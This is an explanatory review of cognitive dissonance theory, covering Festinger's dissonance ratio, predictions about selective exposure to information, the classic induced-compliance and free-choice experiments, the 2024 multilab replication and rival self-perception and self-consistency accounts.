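# Cognitive dissonance and the preference for information that fits what one already believes

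## What does dissonance theory claim, and what does it predict about information?

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the American social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which is called cognitive dissonance, when two things they believe, know or do don't fit together. His central claim was that this discomfort motivates people to get rid of it, much as hunger motivates them to look for food, and to avoid anything likely to make it worse. Most of the research that followed concerns changes of attitude, but the theory also predicts that people who have committed themselves to a position will look for information that supports it and avoid information that counts against it.

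That prediction dates from early in the theory's development. In late 1951 the Ford Foundation invited Festinger to draw together the research on communication and social influence, and his group started with rumours. After an earthquake in India in 1934, most of the rumours that spread widely predicted even worse disasters, and the group was puzzled that frightened people would pass on frightening news. They guessed that the rumours fitted the fear people already felt by giving them something to be afraid of. In the foreword to his book, Festinger recalls that the first implications the group explored were about exposure to information.

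### Cognitions and how they fit together

The basic unit of Festinger's theory is the cognition, any single thing a person knows or believes about the world or herself, such as what she did this morning or how she feels about it. Opinions count too, because people think their opinions are correct and so treat them as knowledge.

Festinger called two cognitions irrelevant if they have nothing to do with each other, such as knowing that a letter may take two weeks to go by boat from New York to Paris and knowing that a hot, dry July is good for the Iowa corn crop. Two cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other. They are dissonant if, considering those two alone, the opposite of one follows from the other. A person who feels afraid while knowing that only friends are nearby holds two dissonant cognitions. *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and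 colleagues, gives the more everyday example of a man who speaks with feeling about cruelty to animals while eating steak at dinner.

Festinger used "dissonance" for both the clash between cognitions and the unpleasant state it produces. Vaidis and Bran (2019), in *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, object that this is like using one word for both going without food and feeling hungry. They would call the clash an inconsistency and keep "cognitive dissonance" for the state. The distinction matters in practice because a person might calm the feeling without resolving the inconsistency.

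The words "follows from" raise a harder problem. Festinger's favourite example is a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her. "Smoking damages health" does not entail "I do not smoke" unless she also wants to stay healthy, and that wish is outside the pair. Festinger more or less conceded this when he discussed a gambler who keeps losing and keeps betting on the same side. Those two cognitions are dissonant only if the gambler wants to win. So the instruction to consider the pair alone cannot be taken quite literally.

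Festinger allowed that one cognition might follow from another through logic, cultural custom or past experience, and perhaps in other senses, so two cognitions might clash for one person but not for another. *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* is loose enough here that an experimenter could look at the results first and decide afterwards whether dissonance had been present. To prevent this, Festinger wanted the researcher to name the two cognitions, say on what ground one implies the opposite of the other, and say which changes would reduce the clash. *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance* also describes the definition of a cognition as vague, though understandably so for work from the start of the cognitive revolution in psychology.

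He also gave an example to show the limits of the concept. A driver has a flat tyre at night on a lonely road and finds that he has no jack. He is certainly frustrated, but there is no dissonance, because nothing he knows implies the opposite of anything else he knows. Dissonance would arise if he then started taking the bolts off the wheel, because doing so would clash with his knowledge that he cannot change the tyre.

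### How much dissonance?

Some dissonance is the normal condition, Festinger thought, because almost any action has something to be said against it. What matters is the amount. For a single pair of cognitions, the amount grows with their importance to the person. For a whole cluster of them, Festinger took the share of the relevant cognitions that are dissonant, with each one weighted by its importance. If D is the summed importance of the cognitions that clash with the one in question, and C the summed importance of those that fit it, then

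dissonance = D / (D + C)

Irrelevant cognitions are not counted. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) restates the rule as the proportion of dissonant to consonant cognitions, which would be D/C. That version ranks situations in the same order, but Festinger's wording divides by all relevant cognitions, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

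Suppose a woman has just bought a small hatchback after hesitating between it and a used estate car. Three things she knows fit the purchase, with invented importance ratings in parentheses: the hatchback is cheap to run (6), it is easy to park (3), and the estate had some rust (3). Two things clash with it: the estate had much more room (5), and the hatchback is noisy on the motorway (3). So C is 12, D is 8, and the ratio D/(C + D) is 8/20, or 0.40.

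Festinger listed three main ways to reduce dissonance. A person can change one of the clashing cognitions, add consonant ones, or lower the importance of the cognitions involved. Here is how each affects the buyer's ratio, compared with undoing the purchase.

| What the buyer does | D | C | D / (D + C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Changes a cognition: decides the car is not noisy after all | 5 | 12 | 0.29 |
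| Adds a consonant one: reads a review praising its reliability (importance 5) | 8 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Lowers importance: decides that room hardly matters to her (from 5 to 1) | 4 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Returns the hatchback and buys the estate | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |

The last row explains why people do not reverse a decision as soon as it starts to bother them. Everything that fitted the old choice clashes with the new one, and vice versa. If the car she picked looked at least as good to her as the other, D cannot be larger than C on the day of the purchase. Switching would therefore leave her worse off, or no better off if the two cars had looked equally good.

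Unlike the other two methods, adding consonant cognitions dilutes the dissonance without removing any of it. D stays at 8 however many kind reviews she reads. To get down to 0.10 this way, she would need to raise C to 72, which would take eleven more reviews as good as the first. Festinger accepted that eliminating dissonance completely requires changing some cognition. But new information is often the easiest thing to get, which is why the theory predicts selective reading.

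The ratio also doesn't reflect the overall importance of a decision. If the buyer decides that cars in general are not worth worrying about and halves every weight, the ratio becomes 4/10, which is still 0.40. Yet Festinger held that more important decisions produce more dissonance. He has to get that from his separate rule about the importance of the elements, because it doesn't follow from the ratio alone. He suspected, though, that playing down the whole matter is not a major way people deal with dissonance after a decision.

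Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues point out that Festinger did not say when a person would use one method rather than another, only that it depends on the situation, the person's habits and much else. This matters for any test of the prediction about information. A buyer who has already talked herself out of minding the noise has less reason to look for positive reviews, and an experimenter who tracks only what she reads could wrongly conclude that the purchase never troubled her. Vaidis and Bran argue more generally that the absence of one response does not show that the person felt no discomfort.

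### Why dissonance has a ceiling

The most dissonance that can exist between two cognitions equals the resistance to change of the less resistant one. As dissonance rises, so does the pressure to change one of the cognitions. When the pressure exceeds the resistance of the less resistant cognition, that cognition changes and the dissonance disappears. Festinger applied the same reasoning to clusters of cognitions, where the least resistant part changes first.

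A cognition resists change mainly because it reflects reality. Someone who sees that the grass is green will find it very hard to think otherwise, as will someone who has bought a car and driven it home if she tries to think she hasn't. To change that cognition she would have to change the fact, which might be painful, costly or impossible, and she might also like the car. Where the facts are largely a matter of what other people agree on, resistance depends on how hard it is to find people who will support the new view. A belief that fits with many others is also hard to drop, because dropping it would create a conflict with each of them. None of this applies to the buyer's opinion about motorway noise, so one would expect that opinion to change long before she sells the car.

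Festinger offered no scale for measuring both dissonance and resistance to change. It is therefore easier to argue that dissonance has a ceiling than to locate that ceiling in a particular person, which is a problem for any prediction that depends on it.

### Decisions and commitment

Festinger thought that dissonance almost always follows a decision. Before choosing, a person is in conflict because she has reasons to favor each option. Choosing ends the conflict, but the reasons remain, and anything good about the rejected option or bad about the chosen one now clashes with what she has done. *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment* describes the same sequence in later vocabulary, using "ambivalence" for the conflict before a decision and "dissonance" for the conflict after it.

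Dissonance after a decision grows with the importance of the decision and with the attractiveness of the rejected option relative to the chosen one, and it shrinks as the options have more features in common. In the car example, the ratio would be just under 0.50 for a near tie and close to zero for an easy choice. Features the options share drop out of the comparison. If the buyer discovers that the hatchback, with its seats folded, holds as much as the estate, the lost room no longer counts against her choice, and the ratio falls to 3/15, or 0.20.

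Commitment makes a cognition more resistant to change. If a car buyer can cancel her purchase tomorrow at no cost, canceling might be the easiest response to any discomfort. Once she has paid and sold her old car, the purchase is hard to undo, so her opinions have to change instead. Later researchers call the cognition most resistant to change the generative cognition, and they classify the others as consonant or dissonant with it. Vaidis and Bran rightly insist that commitment is different from inconsistency. Commitment affects how a person resolves a clash between two cognitions, but the two can clash without it.

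Festinger suggested that some people dislike dissonance so much that they act to prevent it. They put off decisions or let events decide for them. Such a person might drive a new car home and immediately announce that buying it was a mistake, which reverses the decision in her mind even though she keeps the car.

### What people should want to read

Festinger used these ideas to predict that people's response to information depends on their level of dissonance, not simply that they avoid what they disagree with.

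People who feel little or no dissonance have no need to reduce it, so it gives them no reason to seek out or avoid information. A contented car owner might still read articles about her car out of curiosity or for the pleasure of learning, motives that Festinger acknowledged but set aside.

A person with moderate dissonance should look for information that will add consonant cognitions and avoid information that will add dissonant ones. Festinger's smoker eagerly reads anything critical of the research linking smoking to disease, and does not read anything that praises it. The buyer at 0.40 should want the favourable review and leave the road test headed "noisy" unopened.

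When dissonance is near its maximum, the prediction reverses. Suppose that after six months the hatchback's gearbox fails (importance 10), and the car turns out to be expensive to run, so the 6 points for running costs move from C to D. D is now 24 and C is 6, which makes the ratio 0.80. Getting rid of the car would swap the two sums and lower the ratio to 0.20. All that stops her is resistance to changing the decision, which here is the money and trouble of selling. A little more bad news could overcome that resistance, so Festinger argued that a person in this position may actively seek out information that increases the dissonance. For example, she might read other owners' complaints and then sell the car.

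The theory predicts that as dissonance rises, interest in supporting information starts near zero, increases through the middle range and falls close to the maximum. People should be indifferent to opposing information when dissonance is low, avoid it when dissonance is moderate and seek it when dissonance is extreme. This last prediction follows from the ceiling on dissonance, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Unless the experimenter measures dissonance independently, either avoiding or seeking opposing information can count as support. Vaidis and Bran report that researchers have seldom measured the degree of inconsistency in any branch of work on the theory.

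Festinger expected people who meet opposing information by accident or under compulsion to put up quick defences that stop it from taking hold. They might misread it, deny that it is valid, or get away from it as fast as they can. He also expected them to seek out people who agree with them, because that agreement supplies consonant cognitions. The supply is greatest when a whole group experiences the same dissonance at once, as in his study of believers whose prophecy had failed. In 1957, Festinger was fairly satisfied with the evidence on unwanted information but less satisfied with the evidence on what people choose to read, most of which he called "causally equivocal". The experiments designed to settle that question came later.

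### Before the decision and after it

If biased reading is a response to dissonance, and dissonance mostly follows decisions, then people who have yet to decide should read impartially. Festinger made this prediction in 1957, arguing that someone who may soon have to act will want information about every alternative and put up little resistance to any of it. A car buyer who researches this way learns the merits of cars she will not buy, and knowing them will cause her dissonance after the purchase. Festinger added that pure cases are rare, because most people facing a new decision still feel dissonance from earlier ones.

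In *Conflict, Decision, and Dissonance* (1964) Festinger argued that people collect and weigh information impartially until they make a decision, and then do so in favour of what they chose. This claim is sharper than the curve and easier to test, because an experimenter can tell whether somebody has decided far more easily than how much dissonance she feels. Its weak point is the assumption that leaning towards an option has no effect until the choice is made. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* describes the traditional view as holding that selective exposure, the choice of information according to whether it supports one's position, occurs only after a decision. In its three studies, people judged the information they had gathered in favour of their preferred option before choosing as well as after. That result concerns how people evaluate information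 rather than which information they look for, but it does count against a wholly impartial phase.

Experiments on these predictions use different scales, so psychologists compare their results using the effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If recent buyers rate a favourable review 6 out of 9 on average, undecided shoppers rate it 5, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

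## Do people change their attitudes to remove an inconsistency?

Most experiments on dissonance have tested whether people change an opinion that clashes with something they have done. They have mainly used two designs. In an induced-compliance experiment, psychologists lead people to say or write something they disagree with and then measure their attitude. In a free-choice experiment, people rate several things, choose between two of them and rate them again. Both designs produced famous results in the 1950s. Researchers later found a statistical flaw in free-choice experiments and ways to avoid it. Induced-compliance experiments have a more recent problem that is harder to fix.

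### A dollar for a lie

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male students at Stanford University do boring tasks for an hour. Each spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of twelve spools, and another half-hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes so that the tasks would look like the whole experiment.

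The experimenter then gave each student a false account of the experiment's purpose. He said that some participants did the tasks without any introduction, while others first heard from a hired student that the tasks were enjoyable and exciting. Students in the control group went straight to a final interview. The experimenter told the others, with feigned embarrassment, that the hired student couldn't come that day, and offered them either one dollar or twenty to take his place and tell a young woman waiting next door that the tasks had been fun. She was in on the experiment, and once the student had said something positive, she replied that a friend had found it boring. Most students assured her that it was very interesting.

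In the interview, every student rated how enjoyable the tasks had been. The interviewer seemed to be working on a separate survey for the psychology department, and he did not know who had received money.

| Group (20 students each) | Enjoyment of the tasks (−5 to +5) | Wish to do a similar experiment (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

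Festinger and Carlsmith used the ratio D/(D + C) to predict that the smaller payment would change opinions more. Having said the tasks were fun conflicts with finding them dull (D), but it fits with any good reason for saying so (C), such as money. Suppose the dullness has an importance of 6, the wish to help the experimenter 4, one dollar 1 and twenty dollars 8. The ratio is then 6/11, or 0.55, for the student who got one dollar and 6/18, or 0.33, for the one who got twenty. Dissonance is greatest when the reward is only just enough to get the person to speak. The student can't take back what he said, so it is easier to change his opinion of the tasks. If rewards simply strengthened attitudes, the students paid twenty dollars should have changed most, and Buttlar and colleagues describe the result as surprising given the reinforcement theories of the time.

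Arguing harder does not explain why the students paid one dollar changed their attitudes. Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know what each student was paid scored them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The twenty-dollar group scored slightly higher on every measure.

The difference in enjoyment between the two paid groups has a d of about 0.7, and chance would produce a difference that large about three times in a hundred. Their willingness to do another experiment differed in the same direction, but chance could more easily explain that difference. The exclusions are a bigger worry. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 students, all from the paid groups: seven of the 27 assigned to lie for one dollar and four of the 24 assigned to lie for twenty. Some had become suspicious, while others refused the money or told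 the woman the truth. A student who refused to call the tasks fun for a dollar would probably have kept calling them dull. With only 20 students left in each group, excluding a few like him could noticeably raise the one-dollar group's average.

### Eight household goods

Jack Brehm, a doctoral student of Festinger's, ran the first free-choice experiment and described it in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). He had 225 female students at the University of Minnesota rate, on a scale from 1 to 8, eight products worth $15 to $30 each, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a portable radio and a silk-screen print. He presented the session as consumer research and promised each woman one of the products as payment. He told them that because stocks were short, each could choose only between two of the products, which a random schedule had picked.

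In fact he had picked them himself. One was a product she had rated fairly high. The other was either close behind, by half a point to a point and a half, or well behind, by two or three points. Brehm tied up the chosen product in its box and put it with her belongings so that she would believe it was hers. She then read some short product reports and rated all eight products again. (At the end he explained the deception and kept the goods, and only two or three women showed any resentment.)

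Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate again, and Brehm corrected for this. Among women who had read nothing about their two products, a close choice raised the rating of the chosen one by 0.26 and lowered the rejected one by 0.66, so the gap between them widened by 0.92. After an easier choice, the gap widened by 0.62. Psychologists call this widening the spreading of alternatives. Another 30 women received a product as a gift without choosing, and their average rating of it did not change, so ownership alone could not explain the result.

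Brehm used the reports to test whether information makes dissonance easier to reduce. About half of the choosers read about the good and bad points of both products in their choice, and Brehm expected the good points to supply consonant cognitions. The reports did not have the expected effect. Among these women, the gap widened by 0.79 after a close choice and by 0.11 after an easy one, compared with 0.92 and 0.62 among women who had read about other products. Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant. This result does not fit well with the idea that people reduce dissonance by reading, though balanced reports also supply plenty of dissonant material.

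By accident, 30 women had to choose between similar things, such as the toaster and the sandwich grill. Festinger held that shared features reduce dissonance, and in three of the four groups of these women, the ratings moved closer together instead of apart. But the groups had only 4 to 11 members, and Brehm did not correct these figures for drift, so they are weak evidence.

### Ratings can spread when nobody changes

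In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that free-choice experiments can produce a spread between the ratings of chosen and rejected products even if choosing doesn't change how much people like them. A person's rating is an imperfect measure of how much she likes a product, and her choice is a second measure of the same preference. When researchers sort products into chosen and rejected, they are therefore using new information about what she already liked.

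Suppose, for example, that every woman's true liking for a product is either 5 or 7 and never changes, and that each rating is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. A rating of 6 then comes from a true liking of 5 or 7. If these two likings are equally common, the women who rated both the toaster and the lamp 6 fall into four equal groups, one for each combination of true likings. Each woman picks the product she really likes more, or either one if she likes them equally.

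| True liking: toaster, lamp | Product chosen | Average second rating of chosen | Average second rating of rejected | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5 | Toaster | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 5, 7 | Lamp | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 7, 7 | Either | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | Either | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All four groups | | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

The chosen product's rating rises by half a point and the rejected one's falls by half a point, although nobody has changed her mind. That spread is slightly larger than the one Brehm found. Even if the women choose carelessly and pick the product they prefer only three times in four, the gap widens by half a point.

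The same flaw could produce the rest of Brehm's pattern. When two products have similar ratings, the woman's choice shows a good deal about which one she likes more. When the ratings are three points apart, almost everyone takes the higher-rated one, so the choice shows very little and the spread should be smaller. A gift shows nothing about her preferences, so there should be no change. Brehm's correction for drift doesn't help, because he estimated the drift from products that were not part of the choice.

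Brehm also left out 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. He checked that omitting them could not explain his main result, and noted that their ratings had, if anything, moved in the direction of reducing dissonance. If Chen and Risen are right, this shift is to be expected, because a woman who chooses against her own ratings probably rated the products inaccurately the first time, and her second ratings should move towards her choice.

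In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although a narrower version of it holds. So the spread does not have to appear under every assumption about errors in the ratings, but it can appear under quite ordinary ones, which makes an uncorrected experiment poor evidence of attitude change.

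One remedy is to add a control group whose members rate everything twice before choosing. In the toaster example, sorting their ratings by the later choice would also give a spread of one point. Any extra spread among people who chose after the first rating but before the second would have to come from choosing.

Another remedy is to prevent people's preferences from guiding the choice. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010) describes an experiment in which people rated holiday destinations before and after choosing between them blindly. A blind choice reveals nothing about what someone already liked, so in the toaster example it would produce no spread. The participants' preferences still changed. In another condition, a computer made the decision, to test whether people have to choose for themselves. Johansson et al. (2013) tricked people into thinking they had picked an option they had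 turned down, a technique called choice blindness, and also found that choices can affect later preferences.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled the studies whose designs avoided the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) provides the main evidence against this. It reports a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, in which participants had a financial stake in their answers, and it found no sign that merely choosing an option makes people like it more. Publication bias towards positive results can skew a meta-analysis, so a large preregistered experiment deserves real weight against one. But this experiment covered a special kind of decision, and people may find it harder to talk themselves into liking a gamble with stated odds than a beach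 holiday. It seems likely that choosing does change preferences a little in the sort of task Brehm used, and that his figures overstate how much.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

After 1959, researchers studying induced compliance stopped varying the payment and began to vary how free people felt to refuse. Typically, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Some are told that the choice is entirely theirs, while others are simply instructed to write. The second group can justify the essay by telling themselves they had no choice, much as twenty dollars gave Festinger's students a reason for lying. Dissonance researchers came to treat free choice as a necessary condition for attitude change.

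Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. It is the largest dissonance experiment to date, and the journal approved the design and main analyses before data collection began. They modeled it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which 30 students wrote essays about banning alcohol on campus. Croyle and Cooper had measured attitudes before and after the essay, which many dissonance researchers do not do, and had included separate controls for choice and for inconsistency. Their result, from ten students per group, corresponds to an implausibly large effect size (d) of 2.40.

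In nearly all the laboratories, students gave their opinions on several university policies in a survey at least a week before the session. When they came in, they did an unrelated computer task and then read that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. The committee supposedly had enough arguments against the rise and wanted arguments in favour. Two laboratories used other unwelcome proposals: harder exams and classes at six in the morning. Before starting to write, each student called the experimenter over. In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told the student to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter stressed that taking part was voluntary and asked the student to agree and sign a form. Students then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

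A third group, also with high choice, wrote a neutral essay about other topics that future committees might look into. Croyle and Cooper's equivalent group had argued for what they already believed, which might have strengthened their attitude. The neutral essay avoided this problem and let Vaidis and colleagues keep the experimenters from knowing which of the two essays a high-choice student was about to write.

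| | For higher fees, high choice | For higher fees, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

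Students in the high-choice groups felt freer to refuse, but choice had almost no effect on attitude change (d = 0.02, with the data compatible with values from −0.07 to 0.11). Two earlier meta-analyses of induced compliance had estimated the effect at 0.81 and 0.51. The result did not differ reliably between laboratories, some of which had previously found the classic effect. The published figures exclude about a fifth of the students, mainly those who had guessed the purpose of the study or did not plan to stay at the same university.

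Students who argued for higher fees changed their attitudes more than those who wrote a neutral essay, with a d of 0.31 in the high-choice group. The raw change of one point makes this modest effect look bigger than it is, because the neutral group also moved by almost half a point. Part of that movement may be drift, since students started at about 1.6 on a scale that begins at 1, where errors can raise scores but hardly lower them. The essay itself then accounts for about half a point, and the students who wrote it still firmly opposed higher fees.

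Dissonance researchers have traditionally excluded participants who refuse to write the essay or who argue for their own side instead. In the study by Vaidis and colleagues, this would have removed 11% of the high-choice group and 6% of the low-choice group, and the people with the strongest attitudes are the most likely to be excluded. Vaidis and colleagues kept these participants in their main analysis. Excluding them as a check increased the difference between high and low choice from 0.03 to 0.09 of a point, still too small to distinguish from zero.

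The students' feelings only partly fit the theory. Those who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those with a neutral topic, as Festinger would expect. But within the high-choice group, the students who felt worse ended up less favourable to the rise. If people change their opinions to escape discomfort, those students should have ended up more favourable. This analysis was exploratory, and the students were asked about their feelings after they were asked about their attitude, so those who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then. It is also possible that the students who hated the proposal most felt worse and changed their attitudes less.

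### Did the experiment test what it was meant to test?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have long defended the theory, objected in a commentary that the low-choice group felt too free. Its average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier experiments. If these students felt some freedom, they may also have felt dissonance and changed their attitudes for the same reason as the high-choice group. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) raised a similar doubt in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* and suggested that laboratories may have changed since the 1980s. Consent forms now tell every participant that participation is voluntary, which might blur the contrast between the two groups.

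Sleegers, Vaidis and several of their collaborators answered in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen et al., 2024), which collected 61 earlier studies that had reported how free participants felt. In nine of them, the low-choice group felt even freer than the low-choice group in the replication, yet the researchers had interpreted all nine as support for the theory. There is also no agreed level of felt freedom below which dissonance should disappear.

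A weak contrast between the groups, as the objection proposes, would explain a small effect more easily than no effect. The high-choice students rated their freedom two points higher on average. If attitude change rises steadily with felt freedom, the two groups should have differed at least somewhat in attitude change. If it requires some minimum of freedom, more of the high-choice students should have reached it, since ratings in the low-choice group varied widely and many students there felt they had little choice.

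Pauer and colleagues also grouped students by how free they said they felt, regardless of what the experimenter had told them, and reanalysed the data. Among those who had argued for higher fees, only students who reported high freedom changed their attitudes to fit the essay. This is the best evidence that choice still matters. But the researchers did not assign students to feel free, and Sleegers and colleagues point out that a student with strong views might both resent the task and keep the same attitude. Reported freedom and attitude change would then be correlated without either causing the other. Dissonance theory also doesn't obviously explain why, among students who wrote neutral essays, those who felt freer became less favourable to the fee rise.

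The choice of topic could also matter. Vaidis and colleagues pretested 15 policies to find ones that students opposed and cared about. Higher fees scored well on both measures, but students tended to doubt that any of the policies would be adopted, so the team set no minimum for plausibility and chose the most plausible of the suitable topics. Students who don't expect fees to rise have less reason to be troubled by writing an essay in favour of raising them, which might weaken dissonance in both groups. This explanation fits less well with the discomfort that both groups reported, and it would not explain why arguing for higher fees changed attitudes in both.

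The Harmon-Joneses also suspected that the essays were too long, that the opening task made the fee question seem less important, and that students might have attributed their unease to the pandemic. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the limit was three arguments in five minutes, and that unease about COVID-19 should also have removed the effect of arguing for higher fees. They add that if a short task beforehand is enough to prevent dissonance, it is hard to see when anyone would experience it in daily life, since people have nearly always just been doing something else. They doubt that critics would have mentioned essay length if the replication had succeeded.

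The earlier evidence is weaker than its volume suggests. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 studies that had used counter-attitudinal essays and varied choice. The median study had 13.5 people per condition and the largest had 70. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology (d = 0.43) requires 86 people per condition. None of the older studies had a registered plan. If nearly all of that many small studies succeed, either the effect is very large or many failed studies were never published, and the replication makes a very large effect hard to believe.

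### What remains of attitude change

The replication did not vary payment, so it did not test Festinger and Carlsmith's finding, which remains a striking result from 40 paid students that a few exclusions could have shaped. The later claim that people change their attitudes only when they feel free to refuse is much more doubtful. There is good evidence that arguing against one's own view is uncomfortable and changes one's attitude slightly. Inconsistency may be the reason, but students who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may simply find some of them persuasive.

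Work is under way on *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, which is intended to reanalyse these data for all 3,822 students in the final sample and test whether the effect depends on how people define themselves and on how individualistic their country is. Buttlar and colleagues would prefer researchers to use designs that don't depend on choice. They mention a registered replication from 2024 on the "meat paradox", the conflict people feel when they care about animals and also eat them.

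The doubts about choice also affect research on what people read. To test whether dissonance makes people avoid opposing information, an experimenter must first create dissonance, and telling people that they are free to refuse has been a standard way to do it. John Cotton and Rex Hieser's 1980 study of selective exposure, one of the 104 studies that Sleegers and colleagues list, used this method with eight people in each condition.

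## Is inconsistency itself the motive, or a threat to the self?

From the 1960s onwards, psychologists proposed rival explanations for the classic results on attitude change. Daryl Bem explained them without discomfort. Elliot Aronson and Claude Steele attributed the discomfort to people's opinion of themselves, and Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio attributed it to responsibility for harm. Eddie Harmon-Jones agreed with Festinger that inconsistency causes the discomfort, but asked why it does. All of these explanations can account for why students who were paid one dollar liked a dull task more than those who were paid twenty, so the most useful experiments are those for which the explanations predict different results.

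### Attitudes without discomfort

Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1967 as an alternative to Festinger's theory. He argued that people often learn their own attitudes the way they learn other people's, by looking at what they do and in what circumstances. A student who hears himself praise a dull task for one dollar concludes that he must have quite liked it, because a dollar is little reason to lie. A student paid twenty dollars can explain his praise by the money, so he infers nothing about whether he liked the task. In Bem's account, neither student feels any tension that he needs to relieve.

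Bem's best evidence came from people who had not taken part in the 1959 peg-turning experiment. He played them a recorded description of one student's session and asked them to guess how much that student had enjoyed the tasks. On the original scale from −5 to +5, they guessed +0.52 for a student paid one dollar and −1.96 for a student paid twenty. These observers had no dissonance to reduce, so inference alone can produce the pattern. Russell Jones and his colleagues replied in 1968 that the guesses stopped matching participants' answers once observers knew more about what participants had thought beforehand. Bem and Keith McConnell answered in 1970 that participants themselves lose track of what they used to think. Students asked to recall their earlier opinion just after writing an essay tended to report their new one.

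Resolving this stalemate required interfering with the discomfort itself. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a pill, supposedly for a study of memory. The pill was inactive, but they told some students that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects. While waiting for it to work, the students, who opposed banning inflammatory speakers from campus, wrote essays in favour of a ban. The table shows their average support for a ban afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 31.

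| What students expected from the pill | Free to refuse the essay | Told to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| No side effects | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Relaxation | 13.4 | 4.7 |

Students who could blame the pill for feeling tense hardly changed their attitudes. Those who expected the pill to relax them changed most, presumably because they felt tense despite it and attributed all of the tension to the essay. Self-perception theory does not easily explain this result, because all the students in the middle column had freely written the same kind of essay and so should have drawn the same conclusion about their opinions. In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves gave students real drugs but told them the drugs were placebos. A sedative nearly removed the attitude change, and a stimulant increased it.

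The pill study is the best evidence that an unpleasant state helps cause the attitude change, but it had only about ten students per group. It also fits poorly with the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, in which students who had little choice changed their attitudes as much as those who had more. If people feel dissonance even without a choice, the pill should also have affected the students who had little choice, but it had almost no effect on them. The pill study is worth repeating on a scale comparable to that of the replication.

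Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed in 1977 that self-perception and dissonance explain different cases of attitude change. In their experiment, some students argued for a position slightly more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, and others argued for one they rejected. Half of each group could blame any unease on the small booth they were sitting in. Blaming the booth prevented attitude change only among students who had argued for a position they rejected. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* draws the now common conclusion that self-perception applies when a person's inner states are vague, and dissonance when there is a clear contradiction. That seems right, although many everyday opinions are vague enough for Bem's self-perception theory to apply.

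### A threat to the self

Aronson, who had been Festinger's student, thought Festinger had picked the wrong pair of cognitions. In his self-consistency account, "the task was dull" and "I said it was fun" trouble a student only because he thinks of himself as honest and sensible, and deceiving a stranger for a dollar contradicts that. If so, someone with a low opinion of himself should feel less dissonance after behaving badly, because he expected no better.

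The strongest experiments for this account had people say things they believed. In the early 1990s Aronson, Jeff Stone and their colleagues asked students to record a speech urging teenagers to use condoms every time they had sex, and then to recall occasions when they had not done so themselves. The students already agreed with the speech, so they had no opinion to revise, but making it and then recalling their failures showed them that they were hypocrites. In one of these experiments, 83% of the students who did both bought condoms afterwards, compared with half or fewer in the groups that did only one or neither.

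Cooper and Stone later objected that remembering unprotected sex means remembering that one risked disease or an unwanted pregnancy, so the students may have been reacting to possible harm. Research on animals also weakens the case for a threat to the self. In 2010 Louisa Egan, Paul Bloom and Laurie Santos had capuchin monkeys choose between foods without seeing which was which, a design that avoids the statistical flaw in ordinary free-choice experiments. The monkeys later tended to avoid the food they had passed over, and they were unlikely to be protecting a reputation for good judgement. A threat to the self may well make dissonance worse, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

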